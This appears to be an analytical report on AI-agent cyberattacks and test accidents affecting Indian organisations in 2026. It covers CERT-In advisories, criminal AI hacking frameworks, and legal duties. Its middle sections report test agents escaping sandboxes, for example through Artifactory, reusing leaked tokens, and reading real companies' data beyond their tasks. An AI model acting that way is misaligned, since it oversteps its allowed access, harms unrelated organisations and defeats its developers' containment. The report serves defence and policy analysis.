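The thief also has less work to do than the owner. One usable weakness may be enough for a theft, but the owner has to check everything a tool reports and fix the real flaws. Just Security gives the example of cURL, a widely used open-source program, which ended its rewards for reporting flaws after receiving a large number of poor AI-generated reports.

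CERT-In found copies of the frameworks in several countries, some under new names, so a defender who searches for a tool by its old name could miss a copy. The agency did not say how many copies it found. A count would not show how many criminals were involved, because one group can run dozens of copies and some may belong to legitimate testers. A server's location is also weak evidence of who is using it, since anyone can rent one abroad.

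A framework needs an AI model. Criminals can use a provider's model over the internet, in which case the provider may notice and close their account. They can also download a published model and run it on their own servers, where no provider can see what they do. CERT-In did not say which method the attackers used, so it is unclear whether any AI company could have stopped them.

### From days to a few hours

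CERT-In wrote that the tools cut the time between "initial access and final impact" in the campaign from days to a few hours. Initial access is when an intruder first gets in. The agency did not define final impact, but in an attack for money it is presumably the theft or other act that brought the attackers a profit. CERT-In had warned in its May blueprint that AI reduces the time attackers need to find and exploit weaknesses.

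This gives defenders less time to stop an intruder before the damage is done. Suppose a thief enters a lender's systems at 6 pm on a Friday. Staff who discover the intrusion on Monday morning can still save the money if the theft takes three days, but not if it takes four hours. In that case, an alarm helps only if it reaches someone with the authority to block payments before 10 pm on Friday.

The change probably hurts organisations with good detection the most. A victim that took 14 days to detect the intruder, the median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, would have been too late to stop either the three-day theft or the four-hour one. A victim that usually finds intruders within a day could have interrupted the three-day theft but would probably have been too late for the four-hour one.

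CERT-In did not say how many attacks it timed or what it compared them with. "Days" could refer to earlier attacks by the same criminals or to the usual pace of human intruders. The weaknesses the attackers chose may also explain some of the speed, because a person with a working key to a payment system can send a transfer within minutes without AI.

### Several agents at once

The agents in the campaign also worked in parallel for "hours to days", according to CERT-In. The attacks took only a few hours, counted from when an attacker got in. The longer period may include days spent looking for a way in beforehand, or work on several victims at once. CERT-In called the parallel work "consistent with the documented multi-agent capability of these tools", so it is unclear how much of it the agency observed directly.

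Agents working in parallel can cut the time an attack takes from days to hours, even if no agent is faster than a person. If an attack involves 24 hours of work, one person working eight hours a day needs three days. Six agents need four hours if the work divides evenly among them. But some steps usually have to come first. If the first six hours of work cannot be divided, the six agents need nine hours, and adding more agents could never bring the total below six.

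A shortage of skilled people has limited even governments' attacks. Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion, after the attackers had used up their initial technical resources. AI agents ease this shortage because an attacker can start more copies instead of recruiting more hackers.

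Several agents may set off alarms on different systems that look unrelated, and blocking one agent may leave the others running. But many agents running for days produce more detectable activity than one careful intruder, which should help a security team that groups its alarms.

### Second attacks on the same victims

CERT-In reported that victims who "remediated incompletely were attacked again within days, at greater scale". For example, a company might replace the stolen key but forget an old test system that gives access to the same database. The attackers already know how the company's systems fit together, so a second attempt takes less work than the first, and may take very little if their agents saved notes.

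So a victim can't assume the danger is over when an attack ends. The days after a break-in may be the riskiest, because the attackers know the organisation is worth robbing and its staff are tired. The victim should expect them to return until the repair is complete and somebody has checked it from outside.

CERT-In did not say whether "greater scale" meant more money, more systems or more agents. It also did not say how many victims were attacked a second time, or whether any of them had already repaired everything. Complete repair is surely better than partial repair, but the agency's statement doesn't show how much protection complete repair gives.

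### The payment thefts and "Crafty Falcon"

On 9 October, in advisory CIAD-2026-0046, CERT-In warned of attacks on non-bank lenders, digital lenders, payment providers and digital wallet companies. According to The Hacker News, the attackers stole API credentials, which a company's programs use to send instructions to its payment systems. They then ordered transfers into mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. CERT-In thought AI-assisted tools might have played a part. When it published the 15 October advisory, it did not say whether the two sets of attacks were related.

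An update in early November made a connection more likely. CERT-In now called the payment attacks "Crafty Falcon", according to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026). It had found that the attackers were using publicly available AI hacking platforms, which carried out much of each attack with little human involvement. The attackers had returned to victims that had not fully fixed their weaknesses, and increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays. CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the threat "active and ongoing".

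The tools, the motive and the repeat attacks all match the campaign in the 15 October advisory, though different criminals using the same free tools might well behave alike. On 20 November, CERT-In still listed the exploitation of payment systems and the misuse of open-source AI agents as separate subjects of its recent advisories. The two may be one campaign, but that is not a CERT-In finding.

Some headlines implied more about who was responsible than the evidence supports. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026), which adds cryptocurrency exchanges to the list of targets, has "AI Cyber Gang" in its headline, although Crafty Falcon is the name of a campaign and may cover more than one group. CNA's headline uses "Chinese-linked" to describe the tools, but their origin would not make the attackers Chinese, since anyone can download open-source software. NOWLIVO's *CERT-In Warns of AI-Assisted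 Cyberattacks Targeting Indian Financial Firms* (2026) notes that CERT-In did not identify the attackers or confirm state sponsorship.

The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry, and CERT-In jointly warned of "multi-crore unauthorised transactions" in individual cases, according to *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* (Ranjan, 2026). A crore is 10 million rupees. The thieves moved the money on quickly and deleted transaction records, which made the money harder to recover.

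No reliable total exists for losses to AI agents. Madhyamam (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, puts non-bank lenders' losses to cyber fraud at more than 300 crore (3 billion) rupees in three months, but does not attribute that sum to AI agents. IANS names State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and Spandana Sphoorty among the lenders attacked in October. It does not report that CERT-In linked those attacks to Crafty Falcon.

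Payment fraud was also spreading, though CERT-In did not attribute it to AI agents. In its 20 November advisory, the agency described attackers who changed the business records that determine who gets paid, so that the normal payment process sent them the money. The victims included companies outside finance. Separately, CERT-In's threat hunting had found AI agent tools in use against businesses, government organisations, universities and research institutions, so even an organisation that handles no payments has reason to take the October warning seriously.

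### Comparable cases from Google and Anthropic

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving from early uses of AI to "industrial-scale application". The group published a more specific example on 8 September. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours.

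Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* dates the case to the second quarter of the year. The six hours covered planning, building and running the operation, and the agents fixed their own errors. The credentials belonged to third parties, according to The Hacker News, so one break-in put many other organisations at risk.

Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be more than five a minute, but ordinary software can also collect data very quickly once somebody has written it and got it working. The agents probably contributed more by writing and repairing the software, which would otherwise have taken a skilled person's time. The attacker built the system from a general coding tool, so restrictions on ready-made hacking frameworks would not have prevented this attack.

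In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an earlier case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets around the world. According to Just Security, the group automated 80 to 90% of the operation. The group risked discovery because it used Anthropic's own service.

| Case | Reported figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
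| Criminal campaign in India | From days to a few hours | Time from first access to final impact |
| Google's case | Under six hours | Time to plan, build and run the collection of credentials, after the attacker had got in |
| Anthropic's case | 80 to 90% | Share of the operation that AI carried out |

These cases support the claim that agents can carry out long stretches of a real attack, which makes CERT-In's account plausible. The figures can't be combined into an estimate of how much faster agents make an attack. Google's case ended with stolen credentials, whereas CERT-In timed attacks to their final impact, and Anthropic's percentage doesn't measure speed.

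The evidence is much weaker on how common such attacks are. According to CyberInsider, Google's findings came from Mandiant's investigations, its tracking of attackers and activity on its own platforms. These sources are not a random sample of attacks. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Channel Insider that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is an assumption, and "some capacity" could mean only help with writing an email. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* describes the newer practice of giving agents an objective and letting them carry out several stages of an attack. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google considers this a gradual change.

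The models have improved quickly, however. The security company Irregular found that the best ones scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late autumn, according to Just Security. Criminals in 2026 could therefore use agents for work that the agents could not have done a year or so earlier.

### Why "rogue AI" is a poor name for both

The agents did what the criminals wanted. "Rogue" suggests disobedience, so at most it could describe the disclosed cases. Using it for the thefts too shifts attention from the people who decided to steal to the software they used.

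The harm also differs between the tests and the criminal campaign. People whose records a test agent read have reason to worry about where copies might be, while a lender that lost money to the criminals needs its bank to freeze the receiving accounts, perhaps within minutes. CERT-In can question the model providers that came forward about the tests, but nobody has publicly identified the thieves.

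Accidents in testing and deliberate theft need different remedies. A provider can prevent many accidents by isolating its tests properly, setting clear limits and training its models to respect them. Such training does little against a thief who sets no limits, and an agent that followed its user's instructions more faithfully would be a better tool for theft. Stopping thieves takes police work, cooperation between banks and, where they depend on a provider's model, closing their accounts with that provider.

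A single count of "rogue AI" incidents would be misleading for the same reason. If thefts doubled while accidents in testing halved, the total could rise, suggesting that models were becoming less obedient. A government that relied on that total might tighten testing rules when it needed more investigators.

During an attack, though, the victim may be unable to tell whether the agent is under test or run by criminals, because a stranger using a valid key looks much the same in either case. A lender could lose money while waiting to learn the motive, so the organisation has to cancel the key first. If it later learns that a model provider was responsible, it can ask the provider for a record of what the agent read and for the deletion of any copies, which it can't expect from a thief.

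## What organisations and AI developers were told to fix

CERT-In advised Indian organisations to find and replace exposed credentials, close old entry points and narrow what each account can do. Replacing a leaked key protects its owner from thieves as well as test agents. CERT-In asked AI developers to isolate research and evaluation under default-deny egress, a network setting that blocks every outgoing connection except those on an approved list. Isolating a test protects everyone, but only from that test. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have tightened their test environments since July. The outside reviews that OpenAI has described dealt mainly with what went wrong, so it is still unclear how well the fixes work.

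### The measures for organisations

The Hacker News gives the fullest press account of the measures. The first is to search for exposed credentials in source code and its version history, configuration files, customers' apps, cloud storage, and the settings of the systems that automatically build and test software. This search covers two of the openings in the disclosed cases, application configuration and public code repositories. Checking only the source code could miss keys that build tools add to the finished pages.

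CERT-In's next step is to rotate any credential that the search finds, which means replacing it and revoking the old one. The owner should then delete the old credential from the code's history and check that the system refuses it when someone tries it from a computer with no special access to the company's network. This check would reveal, for example, that an administrator had replaced the credential on the main database but forgotten a backup copy. Before rotating a credential, a company needs to know which programs use it, because any that still have the old one will stop working.

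To prevent new leaks, CERT-In wants organisations to scan every commit (a saved change to the code) and every build. Scanning commits can catch keys that developers have typed in, and scanning builds can catch keys that the packing tool adds later. Scanners miss some keys, so CERT-In also advised keeping credentials out of code, configuration files and databases. A program can instead fetch its key at startup from a secrets manager, a protected store for credentials. IMDA's *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* (2026), an advisory from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends such stores for long-lived keys. Wherever possible, it recommends short-lived keys instead, which are useless to anyone who finds them after they expire.

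The advisory also tells organisations to list all their APIs and shut down old, unused and test ones, along with unneeded accounts. CERT-In did not name forgotten APIs as an entry point in the disclosed cases, so on the public evidence this measure matters more against criminals than against AI agents under test.

Least privilege addresses the remaining weakness in the disclosed cases, cloud roles that grant too much access. CERT-In also applied it to "backend-as-a-service" products, which are ready-made databases and login systems that a phone app contacts directly. The app usually has to carry a key that anyone can extract, so only the access rules protect the data. CERT-In therefore told organisations to keep powerful keys out of apps and to test what an anonymous user can do.

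In October, CERT-In told organisations to apply the baseline it had set in May, which includes monitoring central logs, cloud activity and unusual API use. An alarm can limit the damage if somebody acts on it quickly, but monitoring does not close any of the openings. Sunil Sharma of Sophos said in Business Standard that organisations should also isolate testing from production. Companies often forget keys in their own test systems, and a forgotten key does less harm if it gives access only to dummy data.

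### One leak and what each measure would have done

In a hypothetical case, a furniture shop in Pune puts a delivery-tracking page online on 1 March. The page uses a key to look up delivery dates, but the key also gives read access to the whole customer database. The build tool copies the key into a file that every visitor's browser downloads. On 10 June, an AI agent under test is comparing delivery prices when it finds the key and uses it to read the names, addresses and invoices of 300 customers.

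| Measure, taken alone | What would have happened on 10 June |
|---|---|
| Scanning the finished page before publishing it | No access, if the scanner recognised the key |
| Revoking the key before 10 June | No access |
| Deleting the key from the page but leaving it valid | Access, if the agent found an old copy of the page |
| Limiting the role to delivery dates | The agent would have read only delivery dates |
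| Retiring old APIs | The same access, because the key opens the current database |
| Logging who reads which records | The same access, but the shop could see which 300 records the agent read |
| Default-deny egress at the AI developer | No access by this agent, but a thief could still use the key |

Revoking the key is the single measure that would have stopped the access most reliably, because it locks out anyone who has the key and the shop could have done it on any day before 10 June. Logging would only have revealed the access. But the shop can't revoke a key it doesn't know has leaked, and if it puts the new key into the same settings, the next build will publish that one too. To fix this properly, the shop has to move the lookup to its own server, so that the visitor's browser never receives the key.

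If the role also admits anonymous visitors, revoking the key would not stop the agent, because it would not need one. The shop would have to narrow the role instead.

### How default-deny egress works

Egress is traffic that leaves a network. Many networks let a computer connect to any outside address unless somebody has blocked it. Under default-deny egress, a firewall between the agent's sandbox and the internet blocks every outgoing connection whose destination isn't on an approved list. The firewall has to run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change its settings. It also has to control the lookups that turn website names into addresses, since software can hide data in them.

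A default-deny network makes testers' mistakes less dangerous. If they forget to approve a site, the agent can't reach it, and they find out when the test fails. On an ordinary network, an agent they forget to disconnect stays online, perhaps without anyone noticing.

It would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's cases, in which the models were supposed to be offline. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) described a similar accident at the same partner, Irregular. One of its models was told to attack a fictional target whose name happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for operating it.

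The Hugging Face attack shows how the setting can fail. On 9 July OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent from reaching the internet, but the agent got past them by exploiting Artifactory, the internal software store it was allowed to use. An agent could escape through any service on the approved list, so IMDA advised testers to patch and monitor every service a sandbox can reach, and to give it as few permissions as possible.

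In India, the setting would have stopped the agents if their tests did not need the internet. Otherwise, the result would have depended on the list. A narrow list might have let an agent read a public code repository containing a leaked key but blocked the connection to the owner's database. A broad entry for everything a large cloud company hosts could have let the agent reach both.

Cutting off the internet makes some hacking tests less realistic, and it can also make a task impossible by accident. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't reach, so it tried to break out through Artifactory to get them. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Developers should therefore check that an agent can finish each task offline before they disconnect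 it.

### Between no internet and open internet

A list of approved sites can let agents download tools while blocking most other sites. It works badly when it includes a site where anyone can post material or hold an account. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. A list that allowed GitHub as a source of tools might have allowed this too. The model also used an outside service to make a computer in its test environment reachable from the internet, which the same list would have stopped.

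OpenAI had tried another compromise, a web cache that gave some agents internet content under central controls. On 26 May, agents using this cache found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository. One agent then set up a small program on the site to relay web traffic. A cache that only let agents read might have prevented this, but it might have done little to protect the Indian organisations, because CERT-In reported only reading in the disclosed cases.

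Recorded copies of websites are safer. An agent may still find a real key in a recorded page, but it has no live system to try the key on. But recordings go out of date, and functions such as search and login stop working unless somebody rebuilds them. A fully simulated site can respond to the agent but takes more work, and its name must not match a real site's.

Live human supervision is practical if the supervisor approves each new outside system instead of each command. The supervisor also needs clear rules on when to stop a test. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. At the UK institute, the test began on 25 July and had been running for three days when monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff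 then contained the activity within about an hour.

Spending and time limits help with agents that stray after getting stuck. A cap of 1,500 actions would have ended Claude Opus 4.7's run before the model turned from its assigned target to a real company. The cap would not stop an agent that finds a working key in its first minute, and it would spoil a test of how well a model handles very long tasks.

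Recorded websites and a short list of sources for tools would probably be enough for most tests. Developers could then keep live access for the few tests that need it and have a person approve each new system.

### What the AI companies changed

OpenAI's experience in early July is a good reason to be cautious about announced repairs. On 5 July it discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, and it took the store offline. Over the next day or so it removed a shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted what agents could request. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents began reaching the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

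Beyond fixing individual flaws, OpenAI's later plan includes network protections across all its research systems, tighter confinement of agents, regular automated security tests, monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central team for incidents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* also describes a system that inspects the text models process. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, though this varies a lot, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

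Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused two weeks of training and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Many research projects involving Astra, a then-unreleased model, were on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. These pauses are better evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously than a list of planned controls, because they delayed its work in a competitive business.

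Tests run by outside companies need similar changes. OpenAI said on 4 August that it would review how it agrees with partners on internet access, isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Irregular paused the tests concerned, added safeguards and began writing a white paper on running such tests safely.

Anthropic's changes include real-time monitoring, hardened sandboxes and stricter training controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). The monitoring addresses a weakness in its earlier tests, which nobody watched as they ran.

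OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings and help identify improvements, while METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved. These reviews were useful, but they did not test the repairs. In a convincing test, independent specialists would run capable agents inside the new environment, try to break out of it and publish the result. No such test appears to be public for either company.

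Outside scrutiny has already helped at Anthropic. The company's first search for incidents relied on an AI agent and missed a set of records from runs with internet access. The gap was discovered only because METR was due to receive the material. CERT-In withheld the providers' names, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies behind the Indian cases have made any of these changes.

### CERT-In's other AI guidance in 2026

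CERT-In's AI guidance for 2026 began with its April advisory, CIAD-2026-0020. The agency recommended multi-factor authentication, segmented networks and access limited to what each person needs, according to Tech2's *Government issues advisory against AI-driven cyber attacks for MSMEs, organisations and individuals*. CERT-In gave small firms separate advice, including automatic updates and secure backups.

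CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), dated 25 May, turned this general advice into a 38-page programme. It has three phases over 60 days, starting with urgent steps in the first week, such as identifying systems exposed to the internet and turning on security logs. Its suggested deadlines include 12 hours, where feasible, to fix or contain a flaw that attackers are already exploiting in an organisation's most important internet-facing systems. For organisations that run their own AI agents, CERT-In recommended defined limits and permissions, continuous monitoring and a way to shut an agent down in an emergency.

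The blueprint contains surprisingly little on leaked keys, and the October advisory is much more useful. The blueprint's deadlines are for software flaws, and "secrets management" appears only as one item in a table row on application security. A leaked key to live data should have a deadline of 12 hours or less, because the owner doesn't have to wait for a software supplier to write a patch.

Under CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* (10 June 2026), suppliers should keep credentials out of their products, scan their code repositories automatically, and hold evidence that no customer's keys are exposed in public. If an incident affects their products or services, they should tell the affected Indian organisations as early as possible and send CERT-In a copy. This reporting procedure is also a sensible model for test accidents,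 although the guidelines were not written for cases where a provider's agent enters an unrelated organisation's system.

The April and May documents dealt with attackers who use AI and with organisations' own AI systems. In October CERT-In added the possibility that a company's AI test could harm an unconnected organisation. In early November it issued AI security audit guidelines that sort AI systems into four tiers of risk. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that the guidelines do not relax the standards for smaller firms.

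### Who should do the work

Most of the October measures fall to organisations, and a fair objection is that this puts the work on the victims. In the disclosed cases, whoever ran the test created the risk and was best placed to prevent it. Replacing keys protects only the organisation that does it, whereas a provider that isolates its tests properly protects every organisation from them. For test accidents, isolation by a few developers also takes far less work than repairs by many possible victims.

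But any intruder can use an exposed credential. If all the providers isolated their agents tomorrow, a thief could still use the Pune shop's key, and the criminals in CERT-In's other category would ignore a request to restrict their own tools. This justifies the advice to organisations but does not make them responsible for preventing other companies' test accidents, and CERT-In was right to ask both organisations and developers to make changes. Thailand's cyber agency passed on similar advice after the Hugging Face attack. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* recommends that organisations limit outgoing connections to those they need and that developers strengthen containment during training and evaluation.

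A small firm can't afford everything on these lists. Having one person watch for alarms at all times takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. The last phase of the May blueprint includes simulated attacks by specialists, which would also be beyond most small budgets. Replacing 20 keys at an hour each, by contrast, would take half a working week. A firm with little money should start by searching its public code and web pages with a free scanner and revoking any key it finds, then narrow the roles on its customer data. CERT-In allows for this to some extent. In the blueprint it asks organisations to set priorities according to risk, and it has also published 15 basic controls for micro, small and medium enterprises.

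Many small firms don't write their own software, so they may have no code to search. Such a firm can use the June guidelines to ask its supplier for evidence that the supplier scans its repositories and that none of the firm's keys are public. The firm should also agree in advance on who will replace a leaked key, since it may not have the access to do so itself.

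## What Indian law requires and the debate over disclosure rules

In October 2026, Indian law required an organisation to report an intrusion to CERT-In within six hours of learning about it. The organisations in the disclosed cases had noticed nothing, so the six-hour deadline did not start until somebody told them. The same rule may cover a foreign AI company that discovers its own agent inside an Indian system, although CERT-In called the companies' reports voluntary. The duty to warn people when an intruder has read their data was not yet in force. The IT minister later said that AI's risks call for a law, but the government had published no proposal by 6 December.

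### The six-hour rule

Section 70B of *The Information Technology Act, 2000* gives CERT-In its legal powers. The agency may demand information from service providers, data centres, companies and "any other person", and give them binding directions. Anyone who disobeys risks up to a year in prison, a fine or both. A 2023 amendment raised the maximum fine from 100,000 rupees to 10 million. Courts can hear such a case only if an officer authorised by CERT-In brings the complaint.

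CERT-In used this power on 28 April 2022 to issue its Directions, which, unlike an advisory, are orders. Companies and government bodies must report certain incidents within six hours of "noticing" them or being told about them. The AI agents' actions in India easily fit the list of reportable incidents, which includes unauthorised access to systems or data, data breaches and data leaks.

The six-hour deadline for reporting to CERT-In starts only when an organisation notices the access or is told about it by a provider or CERT-In, so the duty falls most lightly on organisations that do the least to detect incidents. Read literally, the rule would require an organisation to report an incident to CERT-In even if CERT-In had just told it about that incident. Many organisations may never notice or be told. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a legal guide, cites a survey in which nearly 73%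 of Indian organisations did not know whether they had ever been attacked.

The Directions also require organisations to keep logs of their computer systems for a rolling 180 days, whether or not they have noticed an incident. When CERT-In published the advisory on 15 October, an organisation that complied would still have had its logs back to 18 April and could have used them to check a provider's account. However, the Directions don't specify that a log must show who read which record.

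### Whether the rule binds a foreign AI company

The Directions apply to any "body corporate", a term that covers companies generally. Their reporting clause is not limited to Indian companies or to the owner of the system that was entered. In a May 2022 FAQ, CERT-In said that the Directions cover foreign companies serving users in India, and that any entity that notices an incident should report it. On that reading, a provider with Indian customers had six hours to report after noticing that its agent had entered an Indian system.

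There are reasons to doubt this reading. Other parts of the Directions, such as the requirement to set clocks by Indian time servers, were clearly written for organisations that run systems used in India, and make little sense for a test laboratory abroad. Courts also tend to read provisions that carry prison sentences narrowly. CERT-In described the reports as "voluntary disclosures", an odd term for something the law already required, though it may have used the term only to encourage other companies to report.

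The wording supports a duty to report more strongly than CERT-In's own description does. The agency could settle most of the doubt by adding an answer to its FAQs on whether a company must report an intrusion by its own agent. More directly, it could use section 70B to order a provider that has already written to it to hand over the record of the test run, since the section's phrase "any other person" is broad enough to include such a provider. Whether it has done so is not public.

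Orders are hard to enforce abroad. The 2022 Directions also required providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another computer, to keep their customers' details for five years. Several large providers removed their servers from India rather than comply. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that India's IT secretary, S Krishnan, acknowledged in July that many VPN providers still serve Indian users from other countries without registering. A large AI company with an Indian office and paying customers has more to lose by ignoring CERT-In than a VPN company does, but a small evaluation firm with no business in India has very little to lose.

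The law may also help explain why CERT-In named no one. Rules made in 2013 generally bar the agency from identifying those who report or suffer an incident unless they consent in writing or a court orders it, with exceptions, including for national security. CERT-In did not cite these rules in the advisory. If they were the reason, the government would probably have to change them before the agency could routinely name providers.

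### Access without permission

Section 43 of the Act makes a person liable to pay compensation for accessing a computer, or copying data from it, without permission from the owner or whoever is in charge. The person is liable even without bad intent. The Act's definition of access includes giving instructions to a computer's memory or communicating with it, so logging in to a database and requesting a record would count.

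Leaving a key in a public file does not give others permission to use it, but an open cloud role is a harder case. Anyone who publishes a web page implicitly permits the public to read it, and a tester could argue that the same is true of a database open to anonymous visitors. That argument is much weaker once the agent can see that the database contains customers' confidential records.

Section 1(2), which dates from the Parliament of India's original *Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), also extends the Act to offences and contraventions that any person commits outside India. Section 75 requires the conduct to involve a computer located in India, which could exclude some of the disclosed cases. If a Pune company rents database storage in Singapore and an agent in California reads it, the victim is Indian but the computer may be outside India. CERT-In referred to the systems of Indian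 organisations without saying where the machines were.

An AI company could not easily avoid liability by calling itself an intermediary, a company that carries or hosts other people's information. The law exempts intermediaries from liability for third-party information, according to NeGD's *The Information Technology Act 2000*, a summary from the government's e-governance division. In the disclosed cases, the AI company's own model was acting, often presumably on instructions from the company's staff or contractors.

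An official in each state hears compensation claims of up to 50 million rupees, and larger claims go to the civil courts. But an organisation can't claim for an intrusion it doesn't know about, or sue a company it can't identify. If the agent only read files, the organisation may also struggle to show much loss. The best evidence of what happened is probably in the logs of the company it would be suing.

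### Dishonest intent and software

Criminal liability is much less likely. Under section 66, an act covered by section 43 becomes a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, if the person did it "dishonestly or fraudulently". In Indian criminal law, acting dishonestly means intending to cause wrongful gain to one person or wrongful loss to another. The section 66C offence of using someone else's password has the same requirement.

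Parliament introduced this test when it rewrote the section in 2008. Under the original Act of 2000, a person committed the offence of hacking only if they destroyed, deleted or altered information, or reduced its value, but it was enough that they knew they were likely to cause wrongful loss or damage. Merely reading data can now be a crime, but knowing that harm is likely is no longer enough, and neither version fits the disclosed cases well.

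An AI agent cannot be prosecuted, because Indian law does not treat it as a person. Its written reasoning might show that it recognised a real company's records, but that would not mean any person did. Section 11 of the Act attributes an electronic record to a person if a system programmed on their behalf sent it automatically. A court could similarly attribute the agent's requests to the company running it, but section 66 also requires a particular state of mind.

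To prove intent, a prosecutor would have to look at the people involved. In *Iridium India Telecom v Motorola* (2010), India's Supreme Court held that a company can commit a crime that requires intent if the people who direct its business had that intent. In the disclosed cases, one of those people would have had to intend the agent to cause wrongful gain or loss. CERT-In's finding that the agents exceeded their tasks suggests that nobody did. The case would be different if a manager had watched an agent open a clinic's files and let it continue because the records were useful.

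Carelessness is easier to show than dishonesty. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, observed after one of Anthropic's incidents that a powerful system in a poorly bounded environment can do harm without malicious intent. It argued that testers should use technical controls to separate simulations from real networks, rather than rely on the prompt. A company that ran tests without such controls after the Hugging Face attack in July could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable, but even recklessness does not amount to dishonesty under section 66.

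Systems that India has designated as critical, whether government or private, are an important exception. Under section 70, gaining or attempting to gain unauthorised access to such a "protected system" is punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the section does not mention dishonesty. Since CERT-In withheld the victims' sectors, outsiders can't tell whether an agent entered a protected system.

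The criminal campaign raises none of these difficulties, because people who steal for money are acting dishonestly whatever software they use.

### Data protection duties that had not started

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 would require organisations to tell people when somebody has read their data without authority, but the Act's duties on organisations are not due to begin until May 2027. The government's notification of November 2025 started the definitions and the provisions that set up a Data Protection Board, and delayed those duties by 18 months. In October 2026, an Indian organisation in one of the disclosed cases therefore had no duty under this Act to tell its customers.

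Once the duties begin, they will apply mainly to the "data fiduciary", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. In the disclosed cases, that would usually be the Indian organisation. A breach includes unauthorised processing that compromises the data's confidentiality, so an agent could cause one by reading a single customer's file, even if nobody kept a copy.

Under the 2025 Rules, the organisation would have to inform each affected person and the Board without delay, explaining what happened, the likely consequences and what people can do to protect themselves. Within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, it would also have to send the Board a fuller report, including any findings about who caused it. The maximum penalties are 2 billion rupees for failing to report and 2.5 billion for failing to take reasonable security precautions. Those precautions would presumably include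 keeping a database key out of public code.

The 72-hour deadline, like the six-hour one, starts only when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so the new reporting duties would not make it notice an agent. But the Rules also require organisations to monitor access to personal data and keep logs for a year, which could improve detection more than any reporting deadline.

The AI company's position is less clear. The 2023 Act covers processing outside India only if it relates to offering goods or services to people in India. A hacking test run in another country is not obviously related to such an offer, even if the company also sells a chatbot to Indians. Lawyers for an Indian customer could argue that the agent processed the data in India because it retrieved the data from an Indian server. The company might reply that the Act exempts some research, but the exemption's standards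 include lawful processing, so unauthorised access would probably not qualify. A provider might still have Indian customers' records in its test logs and owe those customers nothing under the Act.

Until the change in May 2027, section 43A of the Information Technology Act requires a company to pay compensation if its negligent security causes wrongful loss or gain. The section covers only sensitive data, such as passwords, financial details or medical records, so a list of names and delivery addresses would normally be excluded. It also does not require the company to tell anyone about the leak.

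### What Indian officials have said

The government's position on an AI law changed over the year. In November 2025, the IT ministry published AI Governance Guidelines that relied mainly on existing laws and regulators. The guidelines also recommended a national AI incident database, but created no penalty for failing to report an incident. On 19 December 2025, the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

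Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said publicly on 3 July 2026, "We may need to make a new law", according to Kumar. He gave no timetable. He was speaking about AI and cybersecurity generally, before the Hugging Face attack and more than three months before the advisory. Kumar's report does not mention a duty on AI companies to disclose what their agents had done.

On 8 October, a week before the advisory, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper that would form the basis for regulations (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He wanted a "techno-legal approach", combining legal rules with technical solutions. He also said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks (Prokerala, 2026, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*).

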